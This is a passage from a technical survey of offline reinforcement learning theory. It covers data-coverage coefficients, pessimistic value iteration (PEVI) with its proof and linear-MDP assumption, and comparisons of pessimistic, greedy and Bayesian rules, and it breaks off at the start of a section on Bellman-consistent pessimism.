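$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi = \max_{f\in F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f - T^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f - T^\pi f)^2\big]}, \qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi = \max_{f\in F}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f - T^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f - T^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

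The two refined coefficients differ only in whether the square in the numerator is inside or outside the expectation. With the square outside, positive and negative errors can cancel. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi \le C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi \le C_\pi$. Either refined coefficient can replace $C_\pi$ in the error bound for a policy's return, since that error is exactly an average Bellman error under $d^\pi$.

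Cancellation helps even with no restriction on the functions, because $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$ is then the average of the ratio $d^\pi/\mu$ under $d^\pi$ instead of its maximum. Suppose 0.1% of the clinic's records are (High, full), 9.9% are (High, half) and 90% are (Normal, full). The full-dose policy has 10% of its occupancy on (High, full) and 90% on (Normal, full), so $C_\pi$ is $0.1/0.001 = 100$. The average ratio is $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$.

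For linear functions of a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, completeness makes every Bellman error linear in $\phi$ too. Write $\Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ for the data covariance (without subtracting the mean) and $\Sigma_\pi$ for the same matrix under $d^\pi$. Then

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi \le \max_{u} \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top \Sigma_\mu u}, \qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi \le \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\, \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

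The bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$ is finite if the data cover every feature direction that the policy uses. For $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$, the data need to cover only the direction of the policy's average feature vector.

A third linear quantity comes from pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty at every state-action pair. The penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi}$, apart from a small regularisation term. The theorem uses the average of these penalties over the comparator's occupancy, and the square of that average, $\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi}\big)^2$, serves as the coverage coefficient.

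### One dataset, several verdicts

Suppose 99% of the records have features (1, 0) and 1% have features (0, 1), which gives $\Sigma_\mu = \mathrm{diag}(0.99, 0.01)$. Policy A visits the features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Policy B visits (1, 0) 90% of the time and (0, 1) the other 10%.

| Measure of coverage | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density ratio $C_\pi$ | infinite | 10 |
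| Linear bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$ | 100 | 10 |
| Pointwise quantity | 101 | 3.6 |
| Linear bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$ | 1.01 | 1.8 |

For policy A, the average feature vector is (1, 0) and $\Sigma_\pi$ is the identity matrix. The bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$ is therefore $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$, and the bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$ is $1/0.01 = 100$. At both of the policy's feature vectors, $\phi^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi$ is $1/0.99 + 1/0.01 \approx 101$, so the pointwise quantity is also about 101.

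A function whose Bellman error equals the second feature shows how one dataset can produce such different numbers. The error is 1 on a hundredth of the records and 0 on the rest, so its mean square under $\mu$ is 0.01. Under policy A, the error is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its mean square is then 1, a hundred times larger, but its average is 0, so the estimated return is exactly right.

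The value of 1.01 means the data are almost as good for estimating policy A's return as data from the policy itself. The value of 100 means the Q-function estimate may be badly wrong at individual state-action pairs, so $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$ is the appropriate coefficient for anyone who needs the Q-function's shape and not just the return. The value for pessimistic value iteration is 101 because its penalties are all positive and cannot cancel. Error bounds scale as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coefficient, so on this measure alone pessimistic value iteration needs about a hundred times as much data as a coefficient of 1.01 would require to guarantee the same accuracy against policy A.

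The pointwise quantity is never smaller than the linear bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$, but it can be larger or smaller than the bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$. For policy B it is smaller, because a poorly covered direction that the policy visits only a tenth of the time contributes little to an average of square roots.

Many theorems assume instead that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\mu$ is bounded away from zero. Here it is 0.01, and if no feature vector is longer than $\sqrt 2$, the refined coefficients are at most $2/0.01 = 200$ for every policy. The assumption is easy to state, but it does not take into account the policy being evaluated. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest pair, which is at most one over the number of pairs, so the bound grows with the number of pairs even though $C_\pi$ need not.

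The density ratio in the table is infinite because the records never contain the features (1, 1) or (1, −1). Any estimate for policy A therefore extrapolates from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which linearity and completeness justify. If the Bellman errors are not linear, the formulas do not bound them, and even the small coefficients below the density ratio, such as 1.01, guarantee nothing. The refined coefficients require less of the data because they rely more heavily on the function class.

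Algorithms that need only realizability have coverage conditions of their own, which are harder to interpret. Least-squares temporal-difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ) solves directly for the linear function at which fitted-Q evaluation would stop changing. For this it must solve a linear system with matrix

$$A = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',\pi)\big)^\top\big],$$

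and the smallest singular value of $A$ takes the place of a coverage coefficient. In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, with equal weight on the states, $A$ is the number $2.5 - 3\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is −0.2, so LSTDQ finds the correct answer although fitted-Q evaluation diverges. At $\gamma = 5/6$ it is zero, and every value of the parameter solves the equation, even though $C_\pi$ is below 2. Jiang and Xie add that redundant features make the singular value zero and that merely rescaling the features changes it.

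BVFT, which chooses among arbitrary candidate functions, compares them two at a time. For each comparison, it merges state-action pairs whose values are roughly equal under the first candidate and also roughly equal under the second. The data must then cover the policy's occupancy in each merged process instead of the real one. Pushforward concentrability, which bounds every transition probability relative to the data distribution, is sufficient for this.

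### From expert data to exploratory data

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the coefficient of an optimal policy, $C^\star = C_{\pi^*}$, to place datasets on a single scale. At $C^\star = 1$, the data come from an expert, and imitation works well. Data that give every state-action pair a probability of at least $\mu_{\min}$ have $C^\star \le 1/\mu_{\min}$. Practitioners often don't know a dataset's $C^\star$, so Rashidinejad and colleagues ask whether one algorithm can do well across the whole scale without knowing it.

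The candidate algorithm is the lower-bound rule, extended from bandits to decision processes by subtracting a penalty in each round of value iteration. It keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair, so it needs no restricted function class, and the bounds contain the number of states $S$ instead of $\log|F|$. The table gives the 2021 results for $N$ samples, omitting constants and logarithms. A contextual bandit is a decision process with several states but only one decision.

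| Problem | Loss of the lower-bound rule | Lower bound for any algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit, $C^\star \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ |
| Bandit, $1 < C^\star < 2$ | $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ | exponentially small in $N$ |
| Contextual bandit, $S \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/N} + S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/N} + S/N$ |
| Decision process, $C^\star$ within about $1/N$ of 1 | $\dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^4N}$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac{S(C^\star-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}} + \dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$ |
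| Decision process, larger $C^\star$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac{SC^\star}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$ | as above |

The result is cleanest for contextual bandits, because the rule is optimal at every $C^\star$. With ten states and 10,000 samples, the formula gives a loss of 0.001 at $C^\star = 1$, about 0.011 at 1.1 and about 0.033 at 2. Halving the loss takes twice as much data at the expert end, $C^\star = 1$, and four times as much elsewhere.

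The rate is faster near expert data because the optimal action has many more samples than the others. Its penalty is therefore much smaller, and the rule picks it even if its value is only slightly higher. The remaining loss comes from states whose optimal action never appears in the records. With pure expert data, a state with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ records with probability $(1-p)^N$, and $p(1-p)^N$ is less than $1/N$ for any $p$. Summing over the states gives the $S/N$ term. The square-root term comes from states where other actions make up a sizeable share of the records. The total probability of those states is at most of order $C^\star - 1$.

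In a simple bandit, however, if $C^\star$ is below 2, the best arm has more than half the data, so choosing the most frequently sampled arm fails with exponentially small probability. The lower-bound rule cannot match this without losing its good rate at larger $C^\star$. But choosing the most common action works poorly with more than one state, because the bad actions can be concentrated in a few states where they are sampled most often. For any $C^\star$ between 1 and 2, there is a contextual bandit where this strategy loses at least $C^\star - 1$ even with unlimited data.

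For full decision processes, the paper leaves two gaps between its upper and lower bounds. The upper bound requires $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples as the lower bound, a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$. For data between expert and exploratory, the upper bound contains $C^\star$ while the lower bound contains $C^\star - 1$. The paper conjectures that value iteration with penalties is optimal there too. This is difficult to prove because estimated values of later states also affect the comparison between actions, so a smaller penalty no longer guarantees that the optimal action is chosen. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits Li and colleagues with later settling the optimal sample size for model-based methods that estimate every state-action pair separately.

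### When the data miss the best policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove no separate theorem for infinite $C^\star$, but their bandit result implies that without a limit on $C^\star$, no algorithm can guarantee that its loss against the best arm shrinks as data accumulate. They show that for every finite $C^\star \ge 2$, the worst-case loss of any algorithm is at least of order $\min(1, \sqrt{C^\star/N})$, where $N$ is the sample size. If $C^\star$ has no limit, the possible problems at each $N$ include those with $C^\star = N$, where this bound is a constant.

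*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* goes further and states that consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite. This is correct if "improvement" means approaching the optimum, but a learner can still do better than the people who produced the data. Suppose doctors choose equally often between treatments worth 0.6 and 0.2 and never try a third worth 0.9. $C^\star$ is infinite, but the treatment worth 0.6 has a coefficient of 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt{C_\pi/N}$ guarantee relative to any covered arm, so the lower-bound rule approaches 0.6, while the doctors average 0.4.

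They also note that the ratio condition can fail on a small part of the optimal policy's occupancy, which adds a loss that depends on the size of that part. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had already proposed aiming for the best policy within the state-action region that the data cover, instead of assuming concentrability. They make the Bellman update more conservative and show that, in certain settings, the resulting algorithms find approximately the best such policy.

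### Do these results single out pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues show that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules for bandits all have the best possible worst-case loss when the sample counts are fixed. The matching bounds therefore do not imply that the lower-bound rule is better than its rivals. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss is of order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of samples from arm $i$, so it depends on the least-sampled arm.

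The two papers are consistent because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. With fixed counts, a poorly sampled arm may be either the best arm or a bad one, and every rule is wrong in one of those cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the best arm has at least a $1/C^\star$ share of the data. The greedy rule can fail badly on those problems, as it does in their example of a bandit with over nine tenths of its data on the best arm.

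Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule performs close to the best rule for each problem, even with two arms and Gaussian rewards. A rule that favours arm 1 does extremely well if arm 1 is better, but much worse if the arms are swapped. For any rule, there are problems on which some other worst-case-optimal rule has a smaller loss, by a factor that grows without limit as the data increase.

They do find one criterion that favours pessimism. It is the ratio of a rule's loss to the error in estimating the best arm's value when we already know which arm is best. For the lower-bound rule, this ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of samples. For the greedy and optimistic rules, it grows faster on some sequences of datasets. But a large loss counts for less under this criterion if the best arm has little data, so the criterion builds in much the same preference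 as a coverage assumption.

Jiang and Xie reply that return and regret are different objectives under pessimism, and that an algorithm should generally be judged by the one it optimises. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy in the true environment. Maximising return and minimising regret select the same policy when the environment is known, but when it is uncertain, the policy with the highest worst-case return may not have the lowest worst-case regret.

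Suppose the data put arm A's mean between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm B's between 0 and 1. The worst-case return is 0.4 for A and 0 for B, so a pessimistic algorithm picks A. The worst-case regret is 0.6 for either arm, because A's mean could be 0.4 when B's is 1, and B's could be 0 when A's is 0.6. Choosing by a coin flip halves the worst-case regret to 0.3 but lowers the worst-case return to 0.2.

The reply explains why pessimism has no special advantage in Xiao and colleagues' analysis, but it does not fully answer them, because the theorems for pessimistic algorithms also bound a shortfall, $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$ for a comparator $\pi$. Those bounds are useful only when the data cover a good comparator.

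Jiang and Xie describe a third objective, the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy, which Bhardwaj and colleagues studied in 2023. A policy that maximizes this objective is never worse than the reference, as long as the true environment is in the algorithm's set of plausible models. If the reference is the policy that produced the data, its coverage coefficient is 1, so it needs no separate coverage assumption.

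### Averaging over plausible environments

A Bayesian algorithm maximises average return over the environments that remain plausible given the data, rather than return in the worst of them. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches on a two-armed bandit. The dataset contains only arm 0, whose mean reward is 0.5. They fit an ensemble of reward models, whose predictions differ about ten times more for arm 1 than for arm 0.

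With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the conservative algorithm always chooses arm 0. The Bayesian policy can use what it observes during the 100 pulls of deployment, so it briefly tries arm 1 and then commits to whichever arm looks better. It earns slightly less than the conservative policy if arm 1's average reward is below 0.5, and clearly more if it is above 0.5. When arm 1 is the better arm, its $C_\pi$ is infinite, so no guarantee based on single-policy concentrability applies to it.

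To explain the difference, Ni and colleagues define two measures of data quality, a robust-coverage ratio for conservative policies and a Bayesian-coverage ratio for policies that average over environments. On skewed datasets like this one, the robust ratio can grow without limit, while the Bayesian ratio stays bounded because the few environments that the data cover very badly carry only part of the weight in the average. Ni and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal policy then beats the conservative one by a definite margin. On realistic benchmark tasks, their algorithm did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.

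A policy with a bounded Bayesian ratio gains its advantage by pulling arm 1 after deployment, not from any extra information about that arm in the original dataset. This requires a setting where such experiments are acceptable and the policy has time to benefit from them. If a patient receives a treatment only once, the policy has no chance to adapt, and the choice between treatments depends entirely on the prior and the recorded data.

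## What does the theorem for pessimistic value iteration assume?

Pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI, subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of every state-action pair and then acts greedily. Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2020, with a guarantee that requires no assumption about coverage. The core of the proof is short and applies to any decision process, provided that the penalties bound the estimation errors. Most of the assumptions are needed to construct such penalties for a large state space.

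### The algorithm

PEVI handles problems with a fixed number of steps $H$, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. The data are $K$ trajectories of $H$ steps. Rewards and transitions may differ between steps, so the Bellman operator has a step index. For a function $V$ of the state, it is defined by $(T_hV)(s,a) = R_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The algorithm works backwards from the last step.

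1. Set $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and start at $h = H$.
2. Regress the targets $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$ on $(s,a)$. The result $\hat q_h$ is an estimate of $T_h\hat V_{h+1}$.
3. Subtract the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and truncate the difference to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, the most reward that can remain. This gives $\hat Q_h$.
4. Let the policy $\hat\pi_h$ take the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state, and let $\hat V_h$ be that highest value.
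5. Move back to step $h-1$ and repeat.

Suppose doctors first give medicine A, which always leads to state X, or medicine B, which always leads to state Y. Only the second step gives a reward. State X has one treatment, and state Y has a standard one and a rare one. The penalties are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Decision | Records | Estimate | Penalty | Penalised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
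| Step 2, X | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Step 2, Y, standard | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Step 2, Y, rare | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 1, A | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Step 1, B | 1,002 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

PEVI chooses A. Without penalties, value iteration would estimate Y's value at 0.9 and choose B, followed by the rare treatment. If that treatment is really worth 0.2 and the other estimates are right, this mistake loses 0.4 in value. A penalty at the first step alone would not have prevented the mistake, because B has plenty of records there. The penalty on the rare treatment affects the first decision because step 1 uses the penalised value of Y as its target.

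### What the penalty must satisfy

The penalties $\Gamma_h$ form an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data,

$$\big|\hat q_h(s,a) - (T_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } h.$$

The inequality must hold at every state-action pair, including pairs that never occur in the data. But it only has to hold for the functions $\hat V_{h+1}$ that the algorithm computes, and it bounds the error of a single regression, not the distance to the optimal Q-function.

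To see why this is enough, write $\iota_h = T_h\hat V_{h+1} - \hat Q_h$, which is the Bellman error with its sign reversed. For any comparator $\pi$ and a fixed starting state, the loss splits exactly into three sums:

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = -\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

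Jin and colleagues take the optimal policy as comparator and call the three sums spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error. Spurious correlation is the effect that makes the greedy rule choose badly in a bandit, and it is the hardest to control. Intrinsic uncertainty averages the errors under the optimal policy, which does not depend on the data. Optimisation error is zero or negative whenever $\hat\pi$ is greedy for $\hat Q_h$.

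### The proof

Suppose the quantifier's inequality holds. Before truncation, the penalised estimate $\hat q_h - \Gamma_h$ lies between $T_h\hat V_{h+1} - 2\Gamma_h$ and $T_h\hat V_{h+1}$. Truncation preserves both bounds because $T_h\hat V_{h+1}$ lies between 0 and $H-h+1$, so $0 \le \iota_h \le 2\Gamma_h$ everywhere.

The left-hand inequality makes the estimate a valid lower bound on the value of the learned policy. The proof is by induction, as in Jiang and Xie. After the last step, $\hat V_{H+1}$ and $V^{\hat\pi}_{H+1}$ are both zero. If $\hat V_{h+1} \le V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ in every state, then

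$$\hat Q_h \;\le\; T_h \hat V_{h+1} \;\le\; T_h V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1} \;=\; Q^{\hat\pi}_h.$$

The first inequality holds because $\iota_h \ge 0$. The second holds because the Bellman operator averages over next states, so applying it to a larger function gives a larger result. Evaluating both ends at the action of $\hat\pi$ gives $\hat V_h \le V^{\hat\pi}_h$, which completes the induction.

The first sum in the decomposition, with its minus sign, is exactly $\hat V_1(s_1) - J(\hat\pi)$, so it is at most zero. The third is also at most zero, and the right-hand inequality $\iota_h \le 2\Gamma_h$ bounds the second. This leaves

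$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

The loss is at most twice the expected penalty along the comparator's path. In the illustration, the bound for the policy that gives A is $2 \times (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2$, which does not include the large penalty on the rare treatment. For a comparator that gives B and then the rare treatment, the bound is 2.1, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 2. Jiang and Xie derive the same result for discounted problems, with the penalty at time $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

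### Is compliance the only assumption?

Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee for linear MDPs as "assumption-free" because it requires only that the data comply with the decision process. Compliance means that the reward and next state follow the true reward function and transition probabilities, given the current state and action and the records of earlier trajectories. The people collecting the data may choose actions however they like, and may change their policy after each trajectory based on earlier results.

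Some common problems with real records still violate compliance. Suppose doctors gave the full dose mainly to patients who looked frail, and frailty slowed recovery but was missing from the records. The recorded outcomes of the full dose would then be worse than if everyone had received it. Deleting the records of patients who dropped out could also violate compliance.

The theorem is accurately called "assumption-free" with respect to coverage, because its bound holds however little the data cover. Other theorems assume a coverage condition, but here coverage enters through a term in the bound that is large when coverage is poor. The bound is informative only when that term is small.

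The general theorem needs no function class and no structure in the environment, but it assumes a valid uncertainty quantifier. One always exists, because the constant penalty $\Gamma_h = H$ is valid if the regression estimates stay between 0 and $H$. However, the resulting bound on the loss is $2H^2$, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed $H$. A useful quantifier must be small where there are many relevant records. With few enough states, one can be built by counting how often each state-action pair was recorded. In a large state space, the penalty must also bound the error at pairs missing from the data, which is possible only if the function class correctly relates them to the recorded pairs. For this step, Jin and colleagues assume a linear MDP.

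### The linear penalty

Suppose each state-action pair has a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of dimension $d$ and length at most 1. PEVI uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. At each step it computes

$$\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{k=1}^K \phi_h^k(\phi_h^k)^\top, \qquad \Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\phi_h^k$ is the feature vector at step $h$ of trajectory $k$. Online algorithms use the same expression as a bonus that encourages exploration, and PEVI reverses its sign. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019), which analysed the online version, interprets $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ as the effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$. If every pair has its own feature, this number is simply the count of that pair plus one. In a direction that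 the data never enter, a feature vector of length 1 has penalty $\beta$.

In a linear MDP, these penalties are a valid quantifier with

$$\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\delta)},$$

where $c$ is an absolute constant. The factor $H$ comes from the range of the regression targets. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ were a fixed function, the dimension would contribute only $\sqrt d$, as in ordinary linear regression. But $\hat V_{h+1}$ comes from the same trajectories as the regression at step $h$, so the usual concentration inequalities do not apply to it directly. The proof instead bounds the error for all value functions that the algorithm could produce. Those functions depend on the matrix $\Lambda_{h+1}$, which has about $d^2$ entries, and the width of the interval grows with the square root of that number.

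If the data cover the comparator's feature directions well, the average of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ along its path is at most of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ at each step. Summing over $H$ steps and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a loss of order

$$\frac{d^{3/2}H^2}{\sqrt K},$$

up to logarithms. When the comparator's features span only a small, fixed number of dimensions, $d^{3/2}$ becomes $d$. As an illustration, with $d = H = 10$ and all constants and logarithms set to 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 takes ten million trajectories.

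Jin and colleagues also describe reducing $\beta$ by dividing the trajectories into $H$ equal parts and using a different part for the regression at each step. Then $\hat V_{h+1}$ is independent of the data used at step $h$, so $\beta$ falls to order $\sqrt d\,H$. But each regression has only $K/H$ trajectories, which increases the penalties by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Splitting therefore helps when $d$ is larger than $H$. With 100 features and ten steps, the bound falls by a factor of about three.

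### How close is this to the best possible?

For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a compliant dataset for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)}{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}}\right] \ge c,$$

where $c$ is again an absolute constant. The denominator is the sum in PEVI's upper bound, without the factor $2\beta$. Some dependence on how well the data cover the optimal policy is therefore unavoidable.

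The proof uses a problem with three states. The first action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Two actions differ in their chance of reaching the good state, and the learner must determine from the data which is better. Later actions have no effect, so the problem is essentially a two-armed bandit with a reward of $H-1$ for reaching the good state.

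Jin and colleagues call PEVI minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon, but these factors can be large. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\beta$, which is about 100 when $d = H = 10$, before constants and logarithms. Closing this gap completely would reduce the data required by a factor of about 10,000. Minimax optimality is also a worst-case guarantee, so another algorithm can still do better on a particular dataset, as the results on greedy and optimistic rules for bandits showed.

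### Why completeness is not enough

Bellman completeness constrains only the backups of functions in $F$, but PEVI backs up an estimate minus a penalty. The penalty $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ is not linear in $\phi$, so the difference can lie outside $F$.

A small example with two steps, one action in each state, one feature and all rewards equal to 0 shows the resulting error. A patient starts in state U or V, both of which have feature 1. State U always leads to Z, whose feature is 0. State V leads with equal probability to P, whose feature is 1, or N, whose feature is −1. A linear function gives each state a value of $w$ times its feature, for some number $w$. Its backup is 0 at U and $w/2 - w/2 = 0$ at V. The backup of every linear function is therefore linear, so the class is complete.

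Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 trajectories start in U and 100 start in V. Leaving aside truncation and the ridge term, the second-step penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{100} = 0.1\beta$ at P and N, and 0 at Z. The penalised function is $-0.1\beta$ at P and N, so its correct backup is 0 at U and $-0.1\beta$ at V. U and V have the same feature, so a linear function gives them the same value. The regression returns the average over the trajectories, $-0.001\beta$, which is too high at V by $0.099\beta$. But the first-step penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01\beta$, about a tenth of that error.

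More data in the same proportions shrinks the error and the penalty equally, so the penalty never becomes a valid quantifier. The final estimate at V is still below the true value of 0, but the induction no longer proves this because its first inequality fails. A penalty ten times larger at the first step would be enough here, but in general the required factor depends on how the data are split between states with the same features.

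### Closure for every function means a linear MDP

The usual way to avoid this problem is to assume closure for all functions, whether or not they are in $F$, so that the shape of the penalty does not matter. When $F$ consists of all linear functions of $\phi$, Jiang and Xie show that this condition is equivalent to a linear MDP.

In a linear MDP, the backup of any function is linear, as shown earlier. For the other direction, with finitely many states, first take $f = 0$. Its backup is the reward function, which must therefore be linear in $\phi$. Next, choose a state $s'$ and let $f$ be 1 at $s'$ for every action and 0 elsewhere. Its backup is

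$$(Tf)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Subtracting the reward and dividing by $\gamma$ shows that $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is also linear in $\phi$. Since $s'$ was arbitrary, every transition probability is linear in $\phi$, so the MDP is linear by definition. The example with U and V is not a linear MDP, because the two states have the same feature but lead to different next states.

In principle, PEVI's proof can work with a weaker assumption than a linear MDP, because PEVI does not back up every possible function. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* points out that the online proof requires linear backups only for the value functions that its algorithm can produce, which are linear functions plus a bonus, maximised over actions and truncated. The analogous condition for PEVI replaces the bonus with a penalty. This condition is hard to interpret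 as a property of the environment because it refers to the algorithm's own penalties.

Removing the penalty does not necessarily remove the linear MDP assumption either. The same paper proves that if there are finitely many states and each has two actions with different features, then linear functions have linear backups under every policy only if the transitions are linear in $\phi$. The earlier example in which features depend only on the action is complete for the optimal Bellman operator $T$, but it fails this stronger requirement because a policy that takes different actions in different states produces a backup that depends on the transitions.

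Completeness for $T$ alone is a weaker assumption. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) makes this distinction using the inherent Bellman error, which is zero when the backup of every linear function is linear. This definition excludes exploration bonuses from the function class, and the paper shows that zero inherent Bellman error holds in more environments than the linear MDP assumption does.

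*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) resolved the open question of whether pessimism could succeed under this weaker condition with coverage of a single policy, by giving a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm alternates between updating a policy and finding the lowest value for that policy that is consistent with the data, rather than subtracting a penalty at each state-action pair.

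The proof uses the fact that completeness for $T$ extends to linear policies, which choose the action with the largest $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ for some vector $\theta$. If $M$ is a very large number, the backups of the linear functions with weights $M\theta$ and $M\theta + w$ both use the actions that $\theta$ selects, apart from ties. Both backups are linear, so their difference, the expected next-step value of $\phi^\top w$ under that policy, is also linear. Efficient pessimistic learning with linear functions is therefore possible without the linear MDP assumption, which PEVI needs for its pointwise penalties.

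### Kernels and later extensions

Jin and colleagues extend PEVI to kernel regression, which in effect uses a feature vector that may have infinitely many dimensions. They assume that the Bellman operator maps every function with values between 0 and $H$ to a function in the kernel's class with a bounded norm. This closure assumption again covers functions outside the class. The error rates also require the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how much each successive dimension contributes, to fall quickly enough.

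If only finitely many eigenvalues are nonzero, or the eigenvalues decay exponentially, and the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss still shrinks at the rate $K^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. If the eigenvalues decay polynomially, the loss shrinks more slowly. For example, when the $j$-th eigenvalue falls like $j^{-10}$, the eigenfunctions are bounded and the state-action space has two dimensions, the theorem gives a rate of about $K^{-0.26}$. Halving the loss then takes about 14 times as much data, compared with four times at the $K^{-1/2}$ rate.

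Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use trajectories whose rewards are missing. They first learn a pessimistic reward function from $N_1$ labelled trajectories, use it to label another $N_2$, and then run PEVI. For a kernel with $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, the loss is of order

$$H\sqrt{d/N_1} + H^{5/2}\sqrt{d/N_2}.$$

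This rate requires the reward function to be in the kernel's class and the data to cover all the policies under consideration, so it gives up the advantage of single-policy coverage. The second term is also so large that, with ten steps, it equals the first only when there are 1,000 times as many unlabelled trajectories as labelled ones.

*Flow to Control* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) applies PEVI to policies that choose a skill, such as opening a cabinet door, and follow it for $c$ steps. Fewer decisions mean less accumulated error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 10$, the part of the bound that comes from PEVI falls by a factor of nearly ten. The paper assumes that the data cover the optimal policy and that a finite class of low-level policies contains the one that produced the recorded behaviour. The bound also gains a term for behaviour that no available skill can reproduce, and more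 data does not reduce that term. Unlike the definition of a linear MDP used here, the paper's definition multiplies known features of $(s,a,s')$ by an unknown vector. Under that definition, the backup of an arbitrary function need not be linear in any fixed $\phi(s,a)$, so the equivalence with closure for every function does not hold.

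## What does the theorem for Bellman-consistent pessimism assume?

PEVI needs closure for all functions because it backs up estimates after subtracting a penalty from them. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed Bellman-consistent pessimism, which doesn't penalize individual state-action pairs. Instead, it computes one lower bound on each policy's value at the initial state, using only functions in $F$. Ordinary Bellman completeness is then enough, and $F$ need not be linear.

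A more obvious way to get a lower bound for each policy is to estimate its return and subtract the error bound for a complete class. Jiang and Xie show that this would give the desired guarantee, but the learner would have to know $C_\pi$, which appears in the error bound. In problems with several steps, $C_\pi$ depends on which states the policy would reach, which in turn depends on the unknown transitions. Bellman-consistent pessimism gives the same guarantee without requiring the learner to know $C_\pi$.

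### The algorithm

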